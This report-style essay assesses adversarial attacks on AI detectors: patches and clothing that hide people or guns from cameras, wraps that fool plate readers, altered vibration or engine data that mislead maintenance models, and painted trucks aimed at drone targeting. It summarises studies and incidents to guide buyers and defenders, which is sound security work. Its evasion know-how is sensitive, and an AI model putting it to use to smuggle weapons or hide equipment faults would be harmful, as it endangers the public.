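Someone carrying a knife benefits if the detector reports nothing, or only a harmless object such as an umbrella. If it labels the knife as scissors, and both are on the prohibited list, the alarm still sounds and an officer searches the bag. The same happens if it detects a prohibited item that isn't there. An attacker could use false alarms to delay a checkpoint, but they don't help anyone get a weapon through.

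It is hard to judge from the main X-Adv results how much an attack would help a smuggler. Every label in OPIXray and XAD is a kind of knife or scissors, so mistaking one for another lowers mAP without helping the smuggler. The tests also couldn't show a weapon passing as a harmless item, because HiXray, the only dataset with everyday items, contains no weapons. Only a missed detection would have let a knife through in these tests, and the physical results don't report missed detections separately. An operator should ask a vendor how many bags containing a weapon pass without any alarm at the checkpoint's threshold, both with and without an attack.

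## Gun detection and surveillance cameras

An X-ray scanner can reveal a gun inside a bag, but a surveillance camera can find one only after someone has taken it out. Even then, the gun is often small and blurred in a busy picture.

### From video frame to police call

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses a gun detection service from Omnilert, and officials explained how it works after a false alarm in October 2025. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes a service that has covered every school since spring 2024, using more than 7,000 existing cameras. The software searches video frames for people and the objects around them, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. When it detects something that looks like a firearm, it sends an alert. Trained staff in the district's safety office review the image and either cancel the alert or validate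 it and notify the county police. Principals and other staff get the same alerts, but only for their information.

The response can also be partly automatic. Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) describes a platform that can lock doors, send warnings and notify police once a detection is verified. Reviewers see only what the software flags, so nobody checks a frame in which it missed a gun.

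Many systems also filter detections over time before raising an alert. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes an open system that detects weapons, fire and fights, among other things, and never treats a single-frame detection as an event. Dumitru and Spînu argue that without filtering, even an accurate detector would raise too many false alarms to be usable. In their tests on fire and smoke, filtering cut the false-alarm rate from 52% to 4%. They add that most commercial products are closed, so buyers often can't inspect or adjust such rules.

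Filtering has a cost when someone is trying to hide a gun. Suppose the camera gets ten independent looks at a scene, and compare a system that needs one detection with a system that needs three. The rates per look in this table are invented:

| Situation | One detection needed | Three detections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gun in view, found in 50% of looks | Missed 0.1% of the time | Missed 5.5% of the time |
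| Gun in view, patch cuts this to 20% | Missed 11% of the time | Missed 68% of the time |
| No gun, random error in 5% of looks | False alarm 40% of the time | False alarm 1% of the time |
| No gun, misleading object fools 80% of looks | False alarm over 99% of the time | False alarm over 99% of the time |

Requiring more detections before raising an alarm removes random errors, but it does almost nothing to prevent false alarms from an object that looks like a gun in frame after frame. It also makes a moderately effective patch much more useful to an attacker. These effects would be smaller in practice because neighbouring frames aren't fully independent, but a buyer should still ask what the rule is and test the system with it switched on.

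### Walk-through scanners

Baltimore County also uses walk-through scanners called Open Gate. Scanners of this type create an electromagnetic field and measure how metal disturbs it. They don't take a picture, so a printed pattern has no effect on them.

Gun detection systems have other weaknesses, and attackers can get past them without fooling any software. Education Week (2026) reports that a student walked through the metal detectors at a Dallas school in April 2024 and shot a classmate later that day. Police blamed the screening failure on human error. A year later, another student entered the same school through a side door that a classmate had opened, and wounded four people.

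A scanner can find a concealed gun, but only at an entrance while staff are running it, whereas a camera may find a gun anywhere in its view if the gun is visible. Someone who keeps a gun hidden therefore gains nothing from a patch until they draw it. After that, even a patch that worked perfectly would delay the alarm only until a witness called for help or someone heard the first shot. That delay could lead to deaths, but it is a much smaller advantage to an attacker than getting a weapon through a checkpoint.

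### What is known about patches and gun detectors

No published study appears to have tested adversarial patches on a firearm detector. The 2023 survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* concentrates on systems that detect or identify people. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) is a closer match in some ways. It tested patches on detectors of shop products and found that attackers could raise their success rate without direct access to the model's parameters. But a shop can install its cameras for a good view of the goods, while a gun detection service usually has to use a building's existing cameras.

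Guns are hard to detect in surveillance footage even without an adversarial attack. *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a collection of test images, includes 320 by 240 pixel frames from real crimes, in which a handgun may cover only a few pixels. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills half the height of such a frame, a 20 cm handgun seen exactly from the side is about 14 pixels long, and a hand usually hides part of it.

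In *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested six existing video classifiers, which correctly classified 67% to 95% of staged clips but only 65% to 85% of clips from real security cameras. They also trained nine versions of their own classifier, which missed between 4% and 38% of the real clips that contained a gun. The rates for real footage are rough because there were only 100 such clips for training and testing combined.

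An overall detection rate can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set thresholds so that two camera-based detectors would find 95% of fires. The detectors found over 99% of scenes with both flames and smoke, but only about 91% to 92% of scenes with smoke alone, which is often the earliest sign of a fire. Some targets were so small or faint that no threshold could recover them. A gun detector could likewise meet its advertised rate by finding nearly every rifle held in plain view while missing many partly hidden handguns. Buyers should ask for separate results by gun size in pixels.

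Evidence from attacks on person detectors applies only partly to gun detectors. A patch can cover much of a person, but one confined to a handgun would occupy only a few pixels. A larger patch elsewhere would have to affect the detection of an object it doesn't cover. Lee and Kolter achieved this in front of a webcam, but their patch had less effect on distant objects. However, if a detector only just recognises a gun, a small drop in its confidence score would be enough to make it miss the gun.

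If gun-detection software looks for a person before it looks for a weapon, or uses posture as a clue, as *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) proposes, hiding the person could stop the search before it reaches the gun. A system that also searches the whole frame for weapons doesn't have this weakness. Public descriptions of Omnilert's service don't make clear whether it depends on finding a person, so an assessor should ask the vendor.

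### Patches that hide people

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) published the first attack of this kind in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*. A YOLO detector did not detect a person who held the printed patch in front of the camera. Earlier physical attacks had mostly targeted objects that look alike, such as stop signs, whereas people differ in shape, clothing and posture. Thys and colleagues were worried about cameras that guard buildings against break-ins.

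Studies since then have usually given the designer full knowledge of one detector and then tried the patch on others. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, describes its attacker as seeing only the detector's output. But its training method backpropagates through the detector to adjust the patch, so results on that detector are effectively white-box. In digital images, patches tested on the detector they were trained on cut mAP from a nominal 100% to 0.89% on YOLOv2, 6.95% on the newer YOLOv9 and 28.40% on Faster R-CNN.

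The transfer results are harder to interpret, because the text and the table headings contradict each other about which detector was the target. The text is more plausible, because if the headings were right, patches designed on YOLOv2 would defeat YOLOv9 far more thoroughly than patches designed on YOLOv9 itself. If the text is right, patches designed on other detectors still did severe damage, leaving YOLOv9 with an mAP of 15% to 26% and Faster R-CNN with 32% to 44%.

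The physical test provides little evidence about surveillance. Volunteers wore printed patches 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned by 30°, with 20 trials in each position. The patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres. In the study, 1.5 metres counts as far range, but a camera on a corridor ceiling or an outside wall is usually much farther away.

### Visible and infrared cameras together

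Adding a thermal camera should help against an ordinary printed pattern, because the camera records heat rather than colour. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, tested whether one garment could defeat both kinds of camera. They first pasted patches into photographs and counted the share of detections lost at a confidence threshold of 0.5:

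| Detector | 2019 patch, visible light | New patch, visible light | New patch, infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.6% | 54.4% | 85.4% |
| YOLOv5 | 31.4% | 49.9% | 88.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 29.7% | 46.8% | 83.3% |
| DETR | 25.2% | 38.4% | 80.2% |

The infrared detectors were easier to fool than the visible-light ones. If a system raises an alarm when either camera detects a person, the garment has to fool both detectors. For YOLOv3, that would happen about 46% of the time (0.544 × 0.854) if the two detectors fail independently. This estimate is rough because the visible and infrared results come from different sets of photographs. A second sensor still helps, but much less than it would against a pattern made only for visible light.

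The 2019 patch looks far weaker in Long and colleagues' tests than in the April 2026 study, which reports that it cut YOLOv3's mAP to 13.89%. Both teams used the same public collection of photographs of people, but Long and colleagues had trained their detectors further on it, which may have made the detectors harder to fool. They also counted lost detections instead of measuring mAP, and an mAP of 13.89% does not mean that the patch hid 86% of people.

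Long and colleagues also made garments from their ten best patches and filmed people wearing them in a room, an elevator, a shopping mall and a street. They report a success rate above 80%. This is surprising because the digital visible-light rates on these photographs were at most 54%, and patches usually get weaker once printed. Choosing the best ten may account for some of the difference. The paper presents the physical results mainly as example scenes, so it is hard to tell how much the rate depends on the places and people filmed. Beyond 30 metres, the garment worked less well against visible-light detectors but still worked against infrared ones. The team reports that it remained effective at viewing angles of up to 35°.

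### The shirt and the car wrap

Patterned products for the public attracted wide coverage in August and September 2026. The artist Simon Weckert designed a shirt in response to a police trial of AI cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin. A reporter describes trying it in 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. The software drew a box labelled "PERSON" around the reporter. The box vanished when the reporter held up the shirt and came back when the shirt was taken away.

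That shows a real effect on one detector at close range, but without a plain shirt held up in the same way for comparison, it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the pattern. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) says that he tested the shirt on open-source YOLO software, that results vary with the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that he makes no claim about any government system. Reports that the shirt defeats police cameras therefore go beyond what its designer claims.

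Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, worked with the video producers Donut Media to cover a Toyota Yaris in a pattern and drive it past a Flock Safety licence plate camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying in August, before the video was out, "We proved it was effective." He also said his patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he had tried. Fast Company Middle East (2026) reports 31.7 million tests, all of them digital.

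The video, as Carscoops (2026) described it in September, showed a much weaker result. Without a wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said it would save a photograph only if the confidence was at least 75%. The camera still detected the car with the bodywork wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

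Even that success may not be due to the pattern. Covering the windows hides a feature that makes a car recognizable, so a plain wrap might also have fooled the camera. The test involved one car and one camera. It shows that a commercial camera can miss a heavily covered vehicle, but the vehicle would be illegal or dangerous to drive in many places and very easy for a person to spot.

### Overlapping cameras

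A pattern that faces one camera may be out of sight of another. If each camera runs its own detector and any of them can raise the alarm, a person has to evade all of them at every moment. But if all the cameras run the same model, a pattern that fools one will often fool others with a similar view.

Some systems instead combine several views before they decide where people are. Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *Fool the Hydra*, tested two such detectors on footage of a courtyard from seven cameras. They digitally added a patch to every person in every view, a far more extreme attack than one intruder could carry out. This table gives the share of people found:

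| Patch | MVDet | MVDeTr |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| Older patch made for YOLO | 82.6% | 92.9% |
| Natural-looking patch made for one view | 65.3% | 92.6% |
| Patch made for MVDet's seven views | 27.1% | 93.3% |

These patches barely affected MVDeTr, which uses a transformer to combine the views. A different attack, built specifically for MVDeTr, cut its detection rate by 46%, to about 50%. Overlapping views are therefore a strong defence against a pattern copied from the internet, but a weaker one against an attacker who, like the researchers, has the exact detector and footage from every camera. The researchers didn't print any patches.

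More cameras also mean more false alerts. If each of 7,000 cameras raised one false alert a year, the reviewers would receive about 19 a day. Requiring two cameras to agree would remove many of these, but a gun visible to only one camera would never trigger an alert.

### What a false alarm costs

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting with teammates at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, holding a bag of crisps. At 7:04 the gun detection service sent an alert. Safety staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who hadn't seen the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The student told WMAR, a local television station, that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

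No attacker was involved. The Banner reported that the company blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, not to the bag itself. The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology.

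That is true in a narrow sense, since the software sent an alert and people checked it, but the failure came afterwards. Fifteen people had received the alert, and the principal had paused the video to enlarge the image, which the inspector general found could cause a user to miss the message cancelling the alert. The Banner reports that the inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use the same app. A check by trained staff protects people only if nobody can trigger a police response without it.

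A second false alarm followed in the same district in November. According to Hoodline (2025), which cites the television station WBAL, staff moved students elsewhere while police searched Parkville High School and found no weapon.

An attacker could cause false alarms deliberately, and would find it easier than hiding a gun. *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion*, from Tom's Guide, describes clothes that the designer Kate Rose showed at an earlier Def Con conference. They are printed with images of licence plates, which plate readers record as real. Because the plates are readable, the trick doesn't depend on a carefully optimised pattern. A toy or another lookalike might be enough to fool a gun detector. The attack has to succeed only once, and the harm comes from armed officers who believe that someone has a gun. An assessment that covers only missed weapons therefore leaves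 out the error most likely to hurt someone on an ordinary day.

### How false alarms affect the people who check them

Baltimore County's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Because reviewers are right to cancel nearly every alert, they may come to expect a false alarm before they have looked properly. A real gun that is small and blurred will look much like the umbrellas and phones they cancelled earlier. Dumitru and Spînu cite research showing that operators' attention and ability to detect events drop significantly after a fairly short period of continuous monitoring. The effect may not be the same size for people who check occasional alerts instead of watching dozens of screens.

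An attacker could make this worse by triggering more alerts, without defeating the detector. At two minutes each, 19 alerts a day take about 40 minutes of staff time. Ten times as many would take more than six hours. The district would then be under pressure to raise the confidence threshold or stop treating alerts as urgent, and either change would make a real gun easier to miss.

The choice of detector affects this burden more than overall accuracy might suggest. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors that look for missing people in forests. On pictures with nobody in them, one detector produced about 21 false detections per image at a threshold of 0.25, while another produced almost none. The study found that detectors with similar overall accuracy can place very different burdens on rescuers. A school or transit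 agency should therefore ask for the number of false alerts per camera per day, measured on its own cameras over several weeks.

It should also test its reviewers. Supervisors can mix recorded images of guns into the normal stream of alerts, marked in the system so that they cannot lead to a police call, and measure what share the reviewers cancel. If that share rises after a week with many false alarms, the human check is weaker than it appears.

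## Maintenance and condition monitoring

Maintenance systems are designed to detect wear and damage rather than people or weapons. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) describes three approaches to maintenance. Reactive maintenance repairs equipment after it fails. Preventive maintenance services it at fixed intervals, which avoids some failures but discards parts that are still usable. Predictive maintenance uses live measurements to estimate the equipment's condition and often its remaining useful life, which is the time left before it fails or needs servicing.

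Some condition-monitoring systems use images of a surface, taken by cameras on drones, on trains or in hangars. A physical pattern on that surface could in principle mislead the model. Other systems use readings of vibration, temperature or electric current. These readings have no surface to put a patch on, so an attacker has to alter the signal, the sensor or the data link, which is usually harder.

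### Inspection by camera

The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) covers models that look for defects in rail surfaces, fasteners, joints and wheels. One model finds missing fasteners in drone pictures with 98% precision, but precision doesn't measure how many missing fasteners the model overlooked, which matters more for safety. Operators can inspect bridges, power lines and aircraft skin in much the same way.

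No published study appears to have tested a physical patch on a model that looks for defects in infrastructure. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023), which is about misdirecting a drone's flight, mentions white-box and black-box attacks by Raja and colleagues on a classifier that identifies risky regions in images of bridges. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) reports a digital-only test on a classifier that inspects factory products. Three standard attacks, which change the whole image rather than one region, each cut its accuracy to below 30%. The study recommends adversarial training as the best defence, but states that every defence failed against two of the three attacks.

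The most closely related physical evidence comes from detectors that find whole objects from the air. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), patches cut average precision by up to 87.86% in white-box tests and 85.48% in black-box tests. They also misled detectors in physical experiments with scale models, and could work when placed beside an object as well as on it.

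An inspection drone flies close to the surface, so a patch meant to hide a defect would appear much larger and sharper than RAND's did from above the desert. Cracks are also hard to detect even without a patch. *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026) lists faint cracks and degraded images among the main difficulties, so a small drop in score may be enough to hide a crack, as with a small, blurred gun. But the attacker would have to find the crack before the inspectors do, and anyone close enough to place a patch could cover the crack instead. Thermal inspection, which is used to find overheating parts, presents the same obstacle to a printed pattern as thermal cameras that watch people.

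### Reaching the signal

Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, list four ways that noise can enter a vibration signal: moving machinery, the equipment's own circuits, malware that changes the data, and an outside force on the sensor. The last is the closest equivalent to a patch, but they didn't test it. In their experiments and all the other signal experiments described below, researchers changed only recorded or simulated data and did not test attacks on a working machine.

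An attacker who wants to change a plant's data usually has to break into its network first. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* notes that attackers must spend long periods on reconnaissance inside industrial networks, which gives defenders time to find them. This advantage may be shrinking. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reports that security experts say powerful AI models are making specialised industrial systems much easier to attack. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that state-backed attackers are already mapping the control loops of physical equipment. Lee runs a company that sells industrial security, and some of the experts work for such companies, so they have an interest in giving this warning. Still, an assessor shouldn't assume that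 these networks will stay as hard to attack.

### Misdiagnosing a bearing

A fault-diagnosis model classifies a short vibration recording as a specific fault or as healthy. An attacker needs a "healthy" result to hide a defect, or a false fault result to shut down a production line.

Chen and Yan tested six neural networks on recordings from a laboratory test rig at Case Western Reserve University. The recordings cover nine bearing faults and normal running, and every network diagnosed more than 99% of them correctly. The researchers had full knowledge of the networks. With the stronger of their two attacks, they got these average success rates:

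| Network | Any wrong diagnosis | Chosen diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 99.90% | 29.55% |
| LeNet | 99.95% | 9.95% |
| DRNs | 95.20% | 31.25% |
| AlexNet | 96.40% | 96.50% |
| CNN1d | 94.25% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 92.15% | 5.45% |

Part of the gap comes from the targeted attacks using less noise. Chen and Yan call their changes small, but by their own measure the noise had roughly 13% to 25% of the signal's energy in the untargeted attacks and 4% to 12% in the targeted ones. They attribute AlexNet's weakness to its lack of normalisation, a step that rescales the data inside the network. Adding this step made AlexNet harder to attack.

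Most of the misdiagnosed faults were classified as other faults. An operator who stops the machine for any fault would still stop it, but the right repair would be delayed. Chen and Yan report a low success rate for getting a faulty signal classified as healthy, because the two kinds of signal look clearly different.

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, found the same imbalance using recordings from the same rig. The attacker in this study had similar training data but didn't know which type of model was in use, and designed the attack on a surrogate. Against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the attack had very different effects on healthy and faulty bearings:

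| Actual condition | Samples | Wrong about whether there was a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 658 | 498 (76%) |
| Faulty | 3,693 | 3 (0.08%) |

The attack would have caused a large number of false alarms and hidden almost no faults. It was untargeted, so an attack designed to hide faults might hide more of them. The results also depended heavily on the model, since a small neural network raised no false alarms on the same 658 samples. The study altered twelve summary figures, such as the peak and the average, after software had calculated them from the vibration, and a real vibration might not be able to produce the altered combination.

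These two studies support each other less than they appear to, because both used deliberately damaged bearings on the same test rig. A worn bearing in a noisy factory may look much more like a healthy one, which would make it easier to hide.

### Misjudging an engine's remaining life

A remaining-life model returns a number instead of a label. An untargeted attack maximizes the error in that number, in either direction, while a targeted attack pushes the number towards a value the attacker chose. The error matters to the operator if it moves the estimate across the maintenance limit.

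Most of this research uses NASA's simulated data on turbofan engines. An early study, Mode and Hoque's *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020), attacked three neural networks whose typical error was about 6 to 8 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight). The attacks raised the error by 194% to 451%, to between 17 and 39 cycles. Attacks designed on one network and used on another still produced typical errors of 11 to 31 cycles, although all three networks were trained on the same data.

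Mode and Hoque say the attacker aims to cause early or delayed maintenance, but their method maximised the error without choosing its direction. In one case, the estimate of an engine's remaining life fell from 132 to 78, a 41% error that still wouldn't trigger early maintenance if the threshold were 30. Their example of an estimate that rose is unusable because it switches engines partway through and gives percentages that don't match the numbers.

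Yan, Yang and Qiu (2021), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of PHM algorithms*, ran a similar white-box test at GE Research on another part of the NASA data. They report mean squared error, and its square root gives a typical error in cycles:

| Size of the change to the readings | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 16 cycles |
| 0.025 | 421 | 21 cycles |
| 0.045 | 877 | 30 cycles |
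| 0.065 | 1,504 | 39 cycles |

To see what an error of this size could do, suppose an engine has 20 flights left and the airline services any engine whose estimate is 30 or less. A correct estimate of 20 sends the engine for servicing. Now suppose an attacker makes the model read 60, and keeps the error at 40 from then on:

| Flights from now | Actual flights left | Misled estimate |
|---|---|---|
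| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 20 | 0 (the engine fails) | 40 |
| 30 | – | 30 (servicing falls due) |

Servicing would fall due ten flights after the engine failed. However, the attacker has to keep the attack going for 30 flights. A correct estimate would have reached 30 remaining flights ten flights ago, so the attack must have started by then and must last until the failure. If it had an independent 90% chance of working on each flight, it would work on all 30 only about 4% of the time. A device that altered every reading in the same way could do far better, since its successes wouldn't be independent.

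Even without an attack, the GE model in the same example could miss an engine that is close to failure. Its typical error is 16 cycles, so it could easily predict 36 for an engine with 20 flights left, and a limit of 30 would be too low to catch that engine. Real equipment may be harder to predict than simulated engines. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) warn that dividing the US Air Force's records of failed parts among its depots and bases would leave too little data for an algorithm to learn anything useful.

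An attacker who wants to ground an aircraft needs the opposite error, an estimate of 30 or less for a sound engine. If one low reading is enough to ground the aircraft, the attack only has to work once. Mechanics would then inspect the engine and find nothing wrong, so the damage would be mostly lost flying time, unless the attacker could repeat the attack across a fleet.

Yan and colleagues altered data from a simulated chemical plant with 52 measurements, making normal data look more abnormal and faulty data look more normal. The detector's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.94 to as low as 0.62, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Because this result combines both kinds of attack, it doesn't show how many faults would go unnoticed or how often a false alarm would stop the plant.

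*RobustPdM* (Kundu, Siddique and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to Mode and Hoque's work, reports stronger attacks that made errors in remaining-life predictions up to 11 times larger. Training models on attacked data improved robustness by a factor of up to 54. Both results come from the same simulated engines.

### Comparison with ordinary sabotage

Mode and Hoque's attacker attaches a device to the aircraft's internal data network. Someone who can do that can probably damage the aircraft directly, without studying any model. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue more generally that proven methods without AI can serve an attacker better. An attacker who reaches only the network can also replay readings recorded when the machine was healthy, which is simpler than an optimised attack. According to *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026),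 operators can counter replays by checking the noise pattern of genuine measurements. An optimised attack makes more sense against an operator who does this.

The best argument for altering monitoring data instead of sabotaging equipment directly is that a hidden defect takes longer to discover. A cut cable sets off an alarm and someone repairs it, but an engine that wears out looks like an ordinary failure, and investigators may examine the part long before they suspect the data. Altering one data feed could also affect many machines that a saboteur would otherwise have to visit separately.

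An attacker who hides defects from condition monitoring still has to wait for one to develop and can't choose when the machine will fail. In the meantime, a mechanic may hear the faulty bearing or notice the heat. The attack is therefore most useful to a patient attacker who is already inside the network but can't reach the equipment. It could also help a contractor who wants poor work to pass inspection, though forging the inspection report might be easier.

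### Fallbacks that don't depend on the model

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries. Operational technology monitors and controls physical equipment. For predictive maintenance, the guidance describes a model that can read plant data but not change anything, with a log of its inputs and outputs and a statistical check for unusual predictions. This check should catch a late attack on the engine in the example, because the estimate would jump by 40 flights with no repair to explain it. An attacker who started early and raised the estimate gradually would be harder to catch.

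CISA also recommends training staff to check the model's output against other sensor readings, such as temperature or voltage, and against what they can see and hear. Operators should set thresholds for switching from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and be able to make that switch. In late 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency and CISA added ten practices for handling AI incidents, according to Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT*, a vendor's summary that uses the US government's new term for AI.

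In one example, CISA assesses a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early. An operator who copies this assessment should add the risk of missing a failure, which is more dangerous.

Fixed alarm limits, such as a maximum temperature, do not detect tampering that keeps readings within their normal range. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) reports 4,960 digital attacks of this kind on models of nuclear cooling systems. It concludes that no monitor watching one channel at a time could tell the altered readings from normal ones, which is too strong because such a monitor could also check for sudden changes. A fixed limit is still a good second way to detect an equipment fault, provided it uses a separate sensor and a separate data link, because an attacker who controls a shared feed can stop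 both the alarm and the model from detecting the fault.

Inspection at fixed intervals gives similar protection. In the engine example, the failure comes 30 flights after the correct servicing date. An airline that inspected every engine at least once every 30 flights, regardless of the model's output, would always inspect the engine in that window. The inspection would still have to detect the wear, and frequent inspections reduce the savings expected from predictive maintenance.

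Staff also have to be able to inspect machines by hand. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose their manual skills. In a survey cited in OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Running a plant by hand is much more demanding than inspecting it by hand, so the figure may be a poor guide to maintenance crews' abilities. An operator can measure those abilities directly by having crews inspect a random sample of machines without seeing the model's results, then comparing the two sets of findings.

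## Military target recognition

Military target recognition leaves much less time to check a model's answer than machine maintenance, where a crew in doubt can go and look at the machine. The opponent is also an army that can repaint its vehicles, build decoys and see which of them survive.

### Where recognition software is in use

Some recognition models search surveillance footage. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), Ukraine's Vezha system streams battlefield video to analysts and uses an AI tool called Avengers to identify possible targets, which staff can then pass to strike units. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* notes that detectors like these are often the first stage of a chain that ends with a human operator or other software.

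Other software runs on attack drones and does two jobs, tracking and recognition, which news reports often conflate. In tracking, the pilot clicks on a vehicle in the video, and the drone keeps flying towards it even if jamming cuts the connection. The Kyiv Independent likens this to the focus tracking in a digital camera. In recognition, the software finds and labels the vehicle before anyone clicks on it. Tracking doesn't require the software to identify the vehicle, so a pattern that prevents recognition may have no effect on tracking.

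In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could follow a target but couldn't tell targets apart by themselves. One Ukrainian manufacturer said the cameras on small piloted drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, and that the drones had trouble following moving targets. Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve and hit a pile of debris. Both sides were also testing a few drones that reportedly chose their own targets.

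Since then, AI targeting has become routine on at least one type of drone. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet is a US-made fixed-wing drone with a range of more than 200 km. It costs about $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

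OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) describes trials by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the country's defence innovation programme. Drones from six of seven companies passed the test of detecting and striking moving ground targets, but passing a procurement trial is weak evidence of how a drone would cope with a disguised truck. In Vasyl Martyshchenko's October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, a speaker says that AI can put a box on a target a kilometre away before the operator can see it. That is twice the distance at which the drones failed in 2025, but the two remarks may concern different cameras and targets, so comparing them doesn't measure progress.

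In most accounts, people still make the final choice. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source who says that the Bumblebee, a smaller drone from the Hornet's manufacturer, identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from". In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says that the unit's drones can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator, but that its policy is to let the operator decide. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets on their own.

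In reports, "autonomous" can also refer only to a drone's navigation, and paint on a truck can't change a pre-programmed route. A Russian security source cited by Rozouvan said that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly such routes.

### The striped trucks

From late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers posted photographs of military trucks painted in bold, pale stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies them as Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and describes two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. White paint, possibly with some black, was applied over the standard dark green and covers most of each vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

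One blogger wrote that the zebra paint on Russian trucks was meant to confuse Hornets, according to a France 24 article that Modern Ghana also published as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Ukraine was by then hunting trucks and fuel tankers far behind the front. The Azov officer told TWZ that units divide the supply roads into sections and send drones along them in "hunting mode", with intelligence staff setting priorities for which vehicles to hit. In that mode, a drone or its operator has to find a truck before anyone can select it as a target, and the paint might disrupt that search.

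Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns from a very large number of labelled pictures to associate colours, patterns and textures with each label. For Russian vehicles, forest green paint and the letter Z would be obvious cues. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer resembles the training images. The detector's confidence score for the truck could then fall below the detection threshold.

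The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. The paint made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed before firing. UNITED24 Media, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, reports that AI target recognition doesn't depend on judging course or speed. Dazzle's record on ships therefore doesn't show whether it works on trucks.

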